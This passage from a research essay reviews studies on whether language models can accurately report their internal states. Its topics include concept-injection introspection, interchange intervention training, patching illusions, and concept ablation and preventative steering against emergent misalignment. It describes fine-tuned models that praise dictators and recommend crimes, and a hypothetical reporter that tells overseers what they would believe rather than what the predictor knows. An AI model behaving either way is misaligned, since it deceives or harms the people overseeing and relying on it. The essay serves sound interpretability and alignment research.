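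In this experiment, the steering continued while the model wrote its answer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped it at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the response, after about 15 to 43 words on average depending on the layer, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses. They conclude that the model first detects that something is unusual, and that continued steering then sometimes pulls its guess towards the right word. On this account, naming the concept is a case of causal bypassing, because the vector produces the word without the model recognising the concept.

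A direct check is to keep the injection the same and change the question. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Did I See It or Think It?*, using models that accept both images and text. When asked for an injected thought, Gemma 3 27B met their criteria for a correct report and gave the exact word 31.3% of the time. When asked only for the first word that came to mind, it gave the concept 3.3% of the time. Against this baseline, steering alone explains little of Gemma's success. But the baseline depends on the wording of the request, because some wordings have a strong default answer that the steering must overcome. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% after "Name a word" and about 2% after a request for the first word that came to mind.

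The four other models that could follow the simpler request did no better when asked about thoughts. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections but named only 3.3% of the concepts, fewer than the 8.7% it produced from steering alone. A high detection rate therefore does not show whether a model can say what its state contains.

In *Latent Introspection*, the steering ended before the question, so continued steering cannot explain the results. The model had to pick the concept from a numbered list, and the researchers shuffled the list each time, so a tendency to say "death" would not produce the right number. With the most favourable of 24 prompts, they could read the right answer from a late layer 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread. Some information about the concept therefore survived in the model's stored activations and affected which number it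 chose.

Lederman and Mahowald object that an effect of steering may persist without the model recognising it, and the revised version of *Latent Introspection* accepts this limit. The objection matters more for showing self-awareness than for training a reporter, which only has to give answers that depend on the content of the state. Choosing the right number after steering has ended is better evidence of that dependence than saying "yes" during steering.

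### Noticing that something is odd

Singh and colleagues question whether a model that detects injections is detecting that its activations were altered or only that its state is unusual. An experiment with only injected and untouched trials can't distinguish the two, because both are true on exactly the same trials. So they added a third kind of trial, with unaltered activations and a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it.

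Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct detections and very few false alarms, but they also often labelled the prompts about an obsession as injections. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and tended to answer that somebody had altered its activations, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models' reports could therefore be a response to anything irregular.

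Passing this test would not be enough to satisfy Singh and colleagues' definition of introspection, which requires a second-order representation, one that represents something about another of the model's states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation exceeds a threshold could be very accurate without representing the activation as an internal state. Zou and colleagues require less. They count the detection of an internally caused change as introspective access if the report depends on that change and does not merely translate it into words.

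The output of the program in this example depends on the activation's length, so the program does not bypass the state. It would still be useless in the vault, because the length carries no information about the diamond. A direct translator has to report that the diamond is gone when the predictor represents it as gone. It can do this without representing the fact that this is one of the predictor's states, so it may not need second-order representations. The dispute over the word "introspection" therefore does not need to be settled here, but the evidence for a general detector of irregularity is evidence against the view that detection in untrained models already involves reading content.

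A reporter for the vault also has to keep what the camera shows apart from what the predictor believes. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested something similar by showing Gemma one object while injecting the concept of another. With a blank image, Gemma correctly reported the injected concept as a thought 34.7% of the time under a scoring rule that accepted close synonyms. With an unrelated object in the picture, this fell to 2.7%. Stronger injections made Gemma describe the concept as part of the image. At double the usual strength, it did so in 51% of trials with a blank image. With a reworded prompt and no injection, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, naming associations with the picture such as "temptation" for an apple.

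### Reports that follow the prompt

A report can also take its content from the examples that come before the question. Konrad, in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, altered the activations of three open models and asked about states resembling emotions. When the prompt included example answers for a different intervention, the reports moved towards those answers. Stating which mechanism the question was about reduced the effect. Konrad recommends holding the intervention fixed and changing the examples, since a report that depends on the state should then stay the same.

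Asking a model about its state can change that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) examines numerical ratings that models give of their own states. Steering along directions for emotions moves the ratings as expected, so the ratings depend on the activations. But they mostly follow the activations after the question, and there is no strong evidence that they track the state before it. An owner who asks about the diamond wants to know what the predictor represented while it was forecasting the footage. A report that depends only on the state produced by the question would pass a test that intervenes at the moment of asking, but could still miss the earlier state.

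Background text in the prompt also has a large effect on the reports. In *Latent Introspection*, adding a document that explains how a model might access its earlier states raised the detection rate in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. The same document lowered accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B from 75% to 38%. A prompt that brings out accurate reports in one model may suppress them in another, so a failed test is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

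### A route through the network

Tracing the steps between an injection and the answer can show whether the report depends on the altered state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* does this for Gemma 3 27B by breaking the model's computation into features. "Gate" features in later layers are active by default and favour the answer "no". Features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on many of the same gates.

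When the researchers restored the gates to their ordinary values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their injection values on trials without an injection, Gemma falsely reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore influence the answer. They affected naming much less. When the researchers began Gemma's response with a statement that it had detected a thought, restoring the gates lowered the share of correct names from 57.7% to 46.2%. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting a thought and naming it are largely separate.

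This ability comes from post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In the OLMo model, for which several stages of training are public, false positives fell to about zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The lack of false positives in the finished models also depends on the prompt. They appeared when the prompt didn't mention injections, and Gemma made up detections when asked to write a story about an AI system examining itself.

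Zou and colleagues point out that the features in that study come from a separately trained approximation of the network. They worked with the model's own attention heads, which move information between words, in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. One group of 32 heads affects whether the model reports a position or answers "none". In a later layer, one or two heads help select the position. When they made these later heads attend to a different word, the model most often reported that word's position, although the effect was weaker in Gemma.

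This is strong evidence against bypassing for reports of location, because the researchers changed the report by changing an intermediate step, without changing the injection. Neither study shows a similar route for a belief. The evidence carriers respond to disturbances along many directions, which one would also expect from a detector of irregularity.

### What applies to models trained to report

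The evidence on "yes" bias, "apple" guesses, irregular prompts and circuits comes from models not trained for this task. Singh and colleagues limit their conclusions to such models, and expect that training could teach a model to tell altered activations from altered prompts. Training changes which rival explanations are plausible.

Most of the models trained by Fonseca Rivera and Africa do not fit the view that models detect an injection without identifying its content. Five of the seven named the injected concept in more than two-thirds of trials with concepts they had not seen in training, even though the steering did not continue through the answer. The trained Gemma 2 9B also did not react to everything unusual, because it had learned to recognise the directions of the experimenters' vectors.

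Fonseca Rivera and Africa also studied how the trained Gemma detects an injection. The injected vectors start out in different directions at layer 28, but their effects gradually turn towards one shared direction by layer 41. The researchers could predict the effect at layer 41 from the original vector v with the formula Av + b, where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. When they added this predicted effect at layer 41, skipping the layers in between, the probability of a report was 0.503, compared with 0.502 after an ordinary injection and 0.326 when they added the original vector at layer 41.

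The network can therefore report that there is a thought without the layers in which it would otherwise use the concept. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that this late signal does not feed back into the rest of the model's answer, which would help explain why their models failed to resist injections they could detect. A trained reporter might similarly rely on a side branch, like the unused unit in the two-unit network, and correctly report the intervention without reporting what guides the predictor.

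Training can also change the route in a model whose circuit researchers have already traced. After the researchers in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* trained a constant vector to improve Gemma 3's reports, the main gate played a smaller part, and features in late layers contributed more. Evidence about how an untrained model produces a report doesn't settle how the trained one does it, so a trained reporter needs its own controls:

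| Control | Reporter it would expose |
|---|---|
| Ask unrelated questions on which the model is about equally unsure | One that drifts towards "yes" |
| Add a random vector of the same length | One that reacts to any disturbance |
| Push the same concept through the prompt | One that reacts to anything odd |
| Ask for a word without mentioning thoughts | One whose answers come from steering alone |
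| Stop the steering before asking | One that needs the vector while it answers |
| Change the examples in the prompt | One that copies the examples |
| Create the state by another method | One that recognises the experimenter's vectors |

These controls all test the report from outside the network. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* looks inside the network for a shared cause of report and behaviour, which addresses the example of the flat with high ceilings more directly. The researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters to make choices for fictional characters. Both members of a pair chose well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much each part contributed to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

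One test of whether the reports depend on the state they describe was to switch on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and run it on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the full adapter's effect. This comparison doesn't require anyone to understand or verify the report, so it would be valuable for facts that people cannot check. It also applies to a model trained only on choices. Training directly on correct reports might strengthen the shared cause or add a separate store of right answers.

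The scores of the two groups overlap, so the method cannot yet certify an individual reporter. Some accurate adapters had low similarity, and the researchers suggest these may be "correct confabulators", which give true reports through a mechanism unconnected to their choices.

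## Training a network to match a causal model under interventions

A report can be correct after every intervention without depending on the state it describes. Interchange intervention training (IIT) is meant to create this dependence directly. Researchers write a causal model of a task, pair its variables with parts of a neural network, and train the network so that changing one of those parts has the same effect as changing the paired variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021; ICML 2022) introduced the method.

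### Adding three numbers

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the causal model does this in two steps:

s = a + b

y = s + c

The network has two hidden units, L and R, and its output is L + R. The researchers pair L with s. They choose a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, s is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. If they run the model on the base but replace s with its source value, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. They then do the same in the network by recording L for the source and writing it over L for the base. If L plays the role of s, the network's output will also be 12.

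Here are four networks that add any three numbers correctly:

| What the network stores | Output for (1, 2, 3) | With L from (4, 5, 6) | With L from (4, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = a + b, R = c | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| L = a, R = b + c | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| L = a + b + c, R = 0 | 6 | 15 | 19 |
| L = b + c, R = a | 6 | 12 | 16 |

All four networks have zero loss on ordinary sums, but only the one that stores a + b in L passes both swaps. The network that stores b + c passes the swap with (4, 5, 6) by coincidence, because each number in that source is 3 more than the corresponding number in the base. Researchers train on many pairs of inputs because a network can pass a single swap this way.

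The network does not have to store s in any particular format. If L were 10(a + b) and the output were L/10 + R, the network would still pass every swap.

### The loss

Write C for the causal model and N for the network. For a base x and a source x′, let C(x; V ← x′) be the causal model's output for x when the variable V has the value it takes for x′. Let N(x; h_V ← x′) be the network's output after the same swap in the part paired with V. The loss is

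L = Σ ℓ( C(x; V ← x′), N(x; h_V ← x′) )

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs and ℓ measures how far apart the two outputs are. This is a loss of the form L(x, h\*, y\*), with the causal model supplying the label. Researchers usually add the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs. If ℓ is the squared difference, the network that stores only a in L has an ordinary loss of 0 but a swap loss of (12 − 9)² = 9 on the pair above. To reduce it, gradient descent adjusts the weights that come after the swap, and also the weights before it, which receive updates from both the base run and the source run.

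The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, under a given pairing, if for every base and source

C(x; V ← x′) = κ( N(x; h_V ← x′) )

Here κ turns the network's raw output into an answer, for example by picking the label with the highest score. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the equation holds. Demski's standard for a correct translation has the same structure, but interchange accuracy is less demanding. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that interchange accuracy compares only the final outputs and ignores the causal model's other variables and its graph.

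Geiger and colleagues give an example of a network with perfect behaviour that fails some swaps. Its task is to say whether two inputs are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). It computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. The causal model has one variable for each input, paired with h₁ and h₂. Take h₁ from the source (true, false) and put it into the base (false, true). The causal model now has two true values, so it outputs "true", but the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, for an accuracy of 81.25%. After one training update on a single swap, all 32 succeeded and the ordinary answers were unchanged.

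No input gives this network h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5 together, so the training evaluated it in a state that it could reach only through the intervention.

### What a loss of zero guarantees

If the loss is zero, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. No term in the sum is negative, so if the sum is zero, every term is zero. As long as ℓ is zero only when the two answers agree, the network and the causal model then agree on every swap, which is the definition of causal abstraction. The reverse is not true, since the small network above still had a positive loss when it passed all 32 swaps.

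The guarantee requires summing the loss over every pair of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, that means 100 million pairs, so researchers train on a sample and do not expect the loss to reach zero even on that. The guarantee also does not cover inputs outside the sum.

Agreement alone does not specify where in the network each variable is. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), this takes an explicit pairing, which divides the network into separate blocks, one for each variable of the causal model, and a leftover block paired with none. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, showed that the leftover block can cause trouble, because IIT never intervenes on it. They describe a network with three nodes that has to compute 3x + 2, only one of which has a partner in the causal model. Suppose its nodes are

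h₁ = x, h₂ = x, h₃ = −x, y = 3h₁ + 2 + h₂ + h₃

and that the researchers pair only h₁ with a variable. The other two nodes cancel out on every ordinary input and on every swap of h₁, so the network has a loss of zero. But if someone changes h₂ alone from 1 to 5, the output rises by 4.

Gupta and colleagues' stricter version of IIT also swaps the unpaired parts and penalises the network if its output changes. They used it to train 86 small transformers whose internal workings are known, so that other researchers can check whether their circuit-finding methods give the right answer. In comparison networks trained without the penalty, some unpaired nodes affected the output far more than they should have. The penalty works only on inputs like those in training. A part that has no effect on those inputs may still become active on others, such as inputs involving a theft that no person could detect.

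### Three training signals on the same tasks

Geiger and colleagues originally compared IIT with two other ways of using the same causal model. In multi-task training, small classifiers had to read each variable's value from the paired part of the network, and the network's weights changed to make this easier. The loss was computed from the activations without altering them. In data augmentation, the researchers combined pieces of existing inputs into new ones and labeled them with the causal model, which is input-output training. The experiments therefore compared all three kinds of training signal, though on tasks that people fully understand.

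One task used images of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The right answer is the top right digit if the top left digit is 0 to 3, the bottom left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom right digit if it is 7 to 9. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions during training, such as 1, 2 or 3 in the top right. The researchers paired each digit with a quarter of an early layer in an image network.

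| Training | Correct on test images | Correct on test swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

IIT succeeded only if some of the swaps moved activations to a different position, such as from the top left of the source image to the bottom right of the base image. These swaps expose the later layers to digits in positions where they never appeared in the training images. Data augmentation, which did much the same with pieces of the images, came within about three points of IIT. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from new combinations of digits and positions, which changes to the input could also provide.

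A language task gives better evidence that intervening on the network adds something to training on inputs and outputs. The researchers trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The causal model had one intermediate variable, the logical relation between the two sentences' verb phrases. An earlier BERT model had reached about 90% on this task. With IIT on the middle or later layers, BERT got nearly 100% of both the ordinary answers and the swaps right. With data augmentation, it also answered perfectly, but its accuracy on the swaps was very low, which shows that it had learned to answer correctly without acquiring the structure of the causal model.

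In the third task, a network had to convert commands such as "walk to the yellow square" into a series of actions on a grid. The test commands required something that had not occurred in training:

| New in the test | Ordinary | Multi-task | IIT | IIT and multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares | 56.0% | 76.9% | 74.1% | 80.4% |
| Small cylinders | 41.7% | 39.5% | 65.7% | 74.8% |
| Targets to the south-west | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 14.7% |
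| More than 10 actions | 5.7% | 9.1% | 10.2% | 25.8% |

The network had seen yellow circles and red squares, so a yellow square was a new combination of familiar properties. IIT helped with such combinations, though for colours it did slightly worse than multi-task training. On its own, it helped little with targets in a new direction or with longer sequences.

Results also depended on which parts of the network the researchers paired with the causal model's variables. In the digit task, pairing the variables with layers closer to the output did not work. In the grid task, the pairing substantially affected how well the network did on new commands.

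### A larger network as the causal model

The causal model can be another neural network rather than something a person wrote, as in *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2022). In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher", usually by matching its outputs and some of its activations. Wu and colleagues paired layers of the student with layers of a 12-layer BERT teacher and made the same swap of activations between two texts in both networks. They added a loss that trained the student to match the teacher's altered output. In their illustration, they move activations from "The water … solid" into "I ate some …". The teacher then fills the gap with "pizza" and the student with "salad", so training makes the student more likely to predict "pizza".

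For a six-layer student, the best version reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 15.69 to 13.45. Its average score on a set of language tasks rose from 75.8 to 77.1. The gains were modest but consistent across the tasks.

Distillation doesn't require people to understand what the variables mean, but this also limits its use for reporting. A student that reproduced every causal relation in the vault's predictor would be a smaller predictor, and its designers would still have to find out which of its activations represent the diamond.

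### Uses since 2025

Medical researchers have taken up IIT for problems where they know part of the causal structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it for patients with type 1 diabetes. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a version that trains a network to ignore variables that should make no difference. The source input differs from the base only in those variables, so the output should stay the same after the swap. The total loss is

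L = L_task + λ L_swap

where λ sets how much the swaps count compared with the ordinary task.

Other work leaves the network unchanged and trains a map that locates a variable in it. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of prompts, one with a certain feature and one without. A map f converts the language model's activations into new coordinates. The researchers copy a few coordinates from the prompt with the feature over the same coordinates of the prompt without it, convert the result back into activations with the inverse of f, and let the model continue. They train f on the outcome of these swaps.

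*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) tries to do without a human-supplied causal model. Its learner is given each intervention and its effect, but not which parts of the network are critical or redundant, and has to infer the regularities itself. This would suit a predictor that has learned things its designers don't understand, but the training labels describe only the effects of interventions and do not identify what a part of the network represents.

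### Maps that do the computing

When researchers train a map to find a variable, the map may do work that they then credit to the network. Suppose a network stores a, b and c in three separate units and adds them. Someone proposes that it uses a stranger algorithm, which begins by working out e, which is 1 if a is odd and 0 if it is even:

y = 2⌊a/2⌋ + e + b + c

Here ⌊a/2⌋ is half of a, rounded down. The formula always gives the right sum. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), swapping e changes it from 1 to 0 and changes the algorithm's output from 6 to 5. A powerful enough map can read a, b and c off the network's units, compute that the answer should now be 5, and set the units to a state that produces 5, such as the one for (0, 2, 3). The network then passes the test even though it never computes whether a is odd.

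Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. Their theorem relies on similar freedom. It assumes that each layer's state preserves enough information to identify the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it. It also assumes that the set of inputs is countable, that the network has enough parts in a suitable order to pair with the algorithm's steps, and that the network performs the task correctly.

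Their experiments suggest that the last of these is often unnecessary. They matched language models with 31 million and 70 million parameters to an algorithm for identifying who receives something in a sentence, although these models cannot do the task even after full training. Powerful maps also undermined claims about where a variable is. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of items, linear maps found the algorithm's variables much less well in the third layer, which would suggest that the information had become harder to find there, but the difference between layers disappeared with non-linear maps.

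Testing on new inputs can expose some of these false matches. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in the training sentences, it failed. But their maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so designers need to choose the test carefully. Designers can also use only linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences have such representations. Sutter and colleagues think there is already strong evidence that some concepts are non-linear, so a linear map could miss the variable that matters.

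The theorem does not make IIT itself trivial. In the original experiments, the researchers chose the neurons in advance and swapped their values directly, so there was no map that could do the computing. The problem arises if designers use a powerful map to search an existing predictor for the diamond, and a reporter that translates the predictor's state is such a map. This is another case where an easily constructed interpretation makes the desired answers "true".

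### The dispute over patched directions

Restricting the search to linear maps does not rule out every misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃

The input affects the output only through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and although it does depend on h₂, h₂ is 0 for every input. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching h₃ correctly gives an output of 5. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also gives 5, because it changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is then 2 × 2 + 1. The difference in h₁ between the two inputs determines the size of the change, and the change in h₂ affects the output. An experimenter might conclude that this direction carries the input to the output, although it has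 no such role when the network runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in GPT-2 Small. They gave it unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John hands some milk to somebody, so the next word should be "Mary". They searched for a direction that represents which name came first, and patched it to make the model choose the wrong name. They did this in layer 8, in both the MLP (a block of neurons within the layer) and the residual stream (the running total to which each block adds its output).

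| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A reduction of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. Patching one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than patching the whole MLP. Most of this effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output, as expected if the patch had activated a dormant pathway. They do not reject the technique itself, and they regard the direction in the residual stream as genuine.

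In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for illusions would also reject h₃, which both sides consider sound, in the copying network. When they keep only the part of h₃'s direction that affects the output, their patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they leave the shortened vector at its reduced length, and patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling it gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the drop even larger. The misleading direction also passes, because this network has only one output and the part of any direction that affects it lies along (0, 2, 1). The example therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

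Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The misleading direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of the answers, whereas their own studies routinely find directions that change far more, about 85% in one case. They regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. But Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which Wu and colleagues rightly criticise as overfitting.

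Part of the disagreement is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues think the extra directions reflect how a network really distributes information. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in the copying network the distinction is artificial, because rotating the axes makes the misleading direction the one that carries the input. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

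Later researchers have taken precautions while the dispute continues. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, rather than those with the largest effect when patched. It also patches the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, and examines what each subspace contains.

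A dormant pathway is a more serious problem for training than for analysis. An analyst can only find a pathway that already exists, and Liu and Chen's tests suggest that ordinary networks have few. IIT could create one, because it changes the weights so that the network produces the right output after a swap.

### Assembling a concealed theft

IIT could let the vault's designers train on a theft hidden by a screen, which they cannot stage. Suppose they have paired one part of the predictor with the diamond and another with the screen. They start from a scene in which the diamond is safe and in view, then replace the diamond part with its value from an open theft and the screen part with its value from a scene in which a screen stands in front of a safe diamond. The predictor should then forecast footage that shows the diamond, because the screen is up, but the reporter should answer that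 the diamond is gone. A human simulator would answer that the diamond is there, and the swap loss would penalise that answer.

People can label all three scenes correctly, but the combined state represents a theft that would fool anyone watching. It is a new combination of familiar values, like the yellow square. The reporter also has no influence over the change, unlike in Demski's procedure, so it can't introduce a coded note. It might still detect that the combined state is unusual.

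The causal model can leave out what the designers do not understand. Geiger and colleagues specified what should follow once their network had recognised a handwritten 7, but not how it should recognise one. The vault's designers could similarly specify what follows from a theft without specifying how the predictor detects one.

People cannot deliberately leave out something they have never thought of. Suppose the true total in the addition example is a + b + c + d, where nobody has noticed d. For the base (1, 2, 3) with d = 2, ordinary training teaches the network the correct total, 8. After the swap with (4, 5, 6), the total should be 9 + 3 + 2 = 14, but the causal model's label is 12, so a network that has discovered d is penalised for using it. Reducing λ weakens this penalty, but it also weakens the pressure to adopt the structure that people got right.

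Even if the causal model is correct, the paired part may not contain the predictor's best knowledge. If the designers train the predictor to store the diamond's position in a chosen place, using only scenes that people judge correctly, it could learn to store what a well-informed person would conclude about the position. A more accurate representation could develop in an unpaired part and guide the forecasts in harder cases. The reporter would then read the chosen place accurately but miss a theft that the predictor had detected. The human simulator would be in the predictor instead of the reporter. The strict version of IIT would not prevent this, because the two representations would differ only on scenes outside the training data.

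The alternative is to leave the predictor alone and train only the reporter. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) tests whether training changes the reports or the computation in language models trained to make their written reasoning match their internal computation. On questions that require combining two facts, interventions on the strategy that the model described had an effect 61.2% of the time before training and 62.7% after it. The paper concludes that training improved the reports without changing the computation, which is what the vault's owner wants. But if the designers keep the predictor fixed, they can't choose where it represents the diamond. They have to locate that representation with a map, and they may not be able to do so with a map simple enough to trust.

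## Suppressing a concept during training to change what is learned

Designers could look for the concept that a human simulator depends on, which is what the evaluator would believe, and suppress it while the reporter trains. They would not need to locate the diamond in the predictor's state or change the questions and labels. Interchange intervention training, by contrast, needs a causal model to label each swap. By suppressing the concept, designers aim to change which of several equally good solutions training finds, so that training is no longer indifferent, in Friedl and colleagues' sense, between the two reporters.

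Suppose a reporter computes

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

where, as in the earlier two-unit example, h₁ represents whether the diamond is on its pedestal and h₂ whether the camera shows it there (1 for yes, 0 for no). The two are equal in scenes that people judge correctly, so any two weights that add up to 1 give a loss of zero. If both weights start at 0, gradient descent changes them equally and stops at 0.5 each. If the designers hold h₂ at 0 during training, only w₁ can reduce the loss, and it rises to 1. The table shows the reporter's answers once h₂ can vary again:

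| Starting weights | Training | Final weights | Answer if the diamond is safe | Answer after a concealed theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Ordinary | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | h₂ held at 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | h₂ held at 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Suppression turns the reporter that starts with weights of (0, 0) into a direct translator, even though its training data includes no concealed thefts. Suppression doesn't fix a reporter that starts as a human simulator, with weights of (0, 1). Training doesn't change w₂ while h₂ is 0, so the reporter relies on the camera again once h₂ is restored.

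### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Researchers have tried suppression mainly on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that this behavior largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. A model can therefore fit the original data in at least two ways, by learning to write insecure code or by learning to play a malicious character who writes it.

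The training method affects which solution a model learns. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. Training a small adapter made 3.4% of its answers to general questions misaligned, while training all the weights made only 0.3% misaligned. They suggest that playing a misaligned character is an easy way to reduce the loss when training can change little of the model, and that when training can change more, the model learns the coding task separately.

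Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), also from 2025, blocks the unwanted solution directly:

1. Find directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept. The candidates are either the main directions in which the activations vary or the features of a sparse autoencoder, and researchers interpret them to choose the relevant ones.
2. Project these directions out of the activations every time the model runs during fine-tuning.
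3. After fine-tuning, stop projecting and run the model normally.

If the directions v₁, v₂, … have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the projection is

h ← h − Σ (vᵢ · h) vᵢ

This projection removes the component of h along each direction vᵢ and leaves the rest unchanged. During training, earlier layers can't reduce the loss by writing along vᵢ, because the projection deletes whatever they write there. The weights that read the projected h don't learn to use vᵢ, because the component along it is always zero.

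Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, list results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters:

| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on the trained task |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.9% |
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with main directions | 0.5% | 84.8% |
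| CAFT with sparse autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |

The version of CAFT that removed the main directions kept 83% of the increase in insecure code that ordinary fine-tuning produced. Drake and Eberstadt report that CAFT also reduced misalignment about sixfold in a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters.

Drake and Eberstadt projected out a single direction, computed from misaligned answers, and misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%. Projecting out a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%, which suggests that the larger drop wasn't just due to the disruption that removing any direction might cause in training.

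Nadaf found the directions before harmful fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once as careful. Because the responses were identical, the differences in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf projected out the main directions of difference throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out random directions instead left it at 27.5%. Projecting the same directions out of a model that had already become misaligned removed only about a third of the misalignment.

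### Adding the concept instead of removing it

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a concept during training instead of suppressing it. Researchers compute a persona vector for a trait such as "evil" in the same way as other steering vectors, from responses that show the trait and responses that don't. They add this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the model can then fit the data without moving in that direction itself.

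Suppose the loss on some harmful training data is lowest when the activation along the "evil" direction is 3, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce an activation of 3. If the researchers add 3 during training, the weights don't need to change, and the activation returns to 0 when the steering stops. If the researchers subtract 2 instead, the weights have to produce 5, so when the steering stops, the model is more evil than it would have been after ordinary fine-tuning.

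Steering a model away from a concept during training can backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned direction, misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. Steering in random directions did not raise misalignment in either model. Projecting the direction out prevents the weights from compensating along it, because projection deletes whatever they add there.

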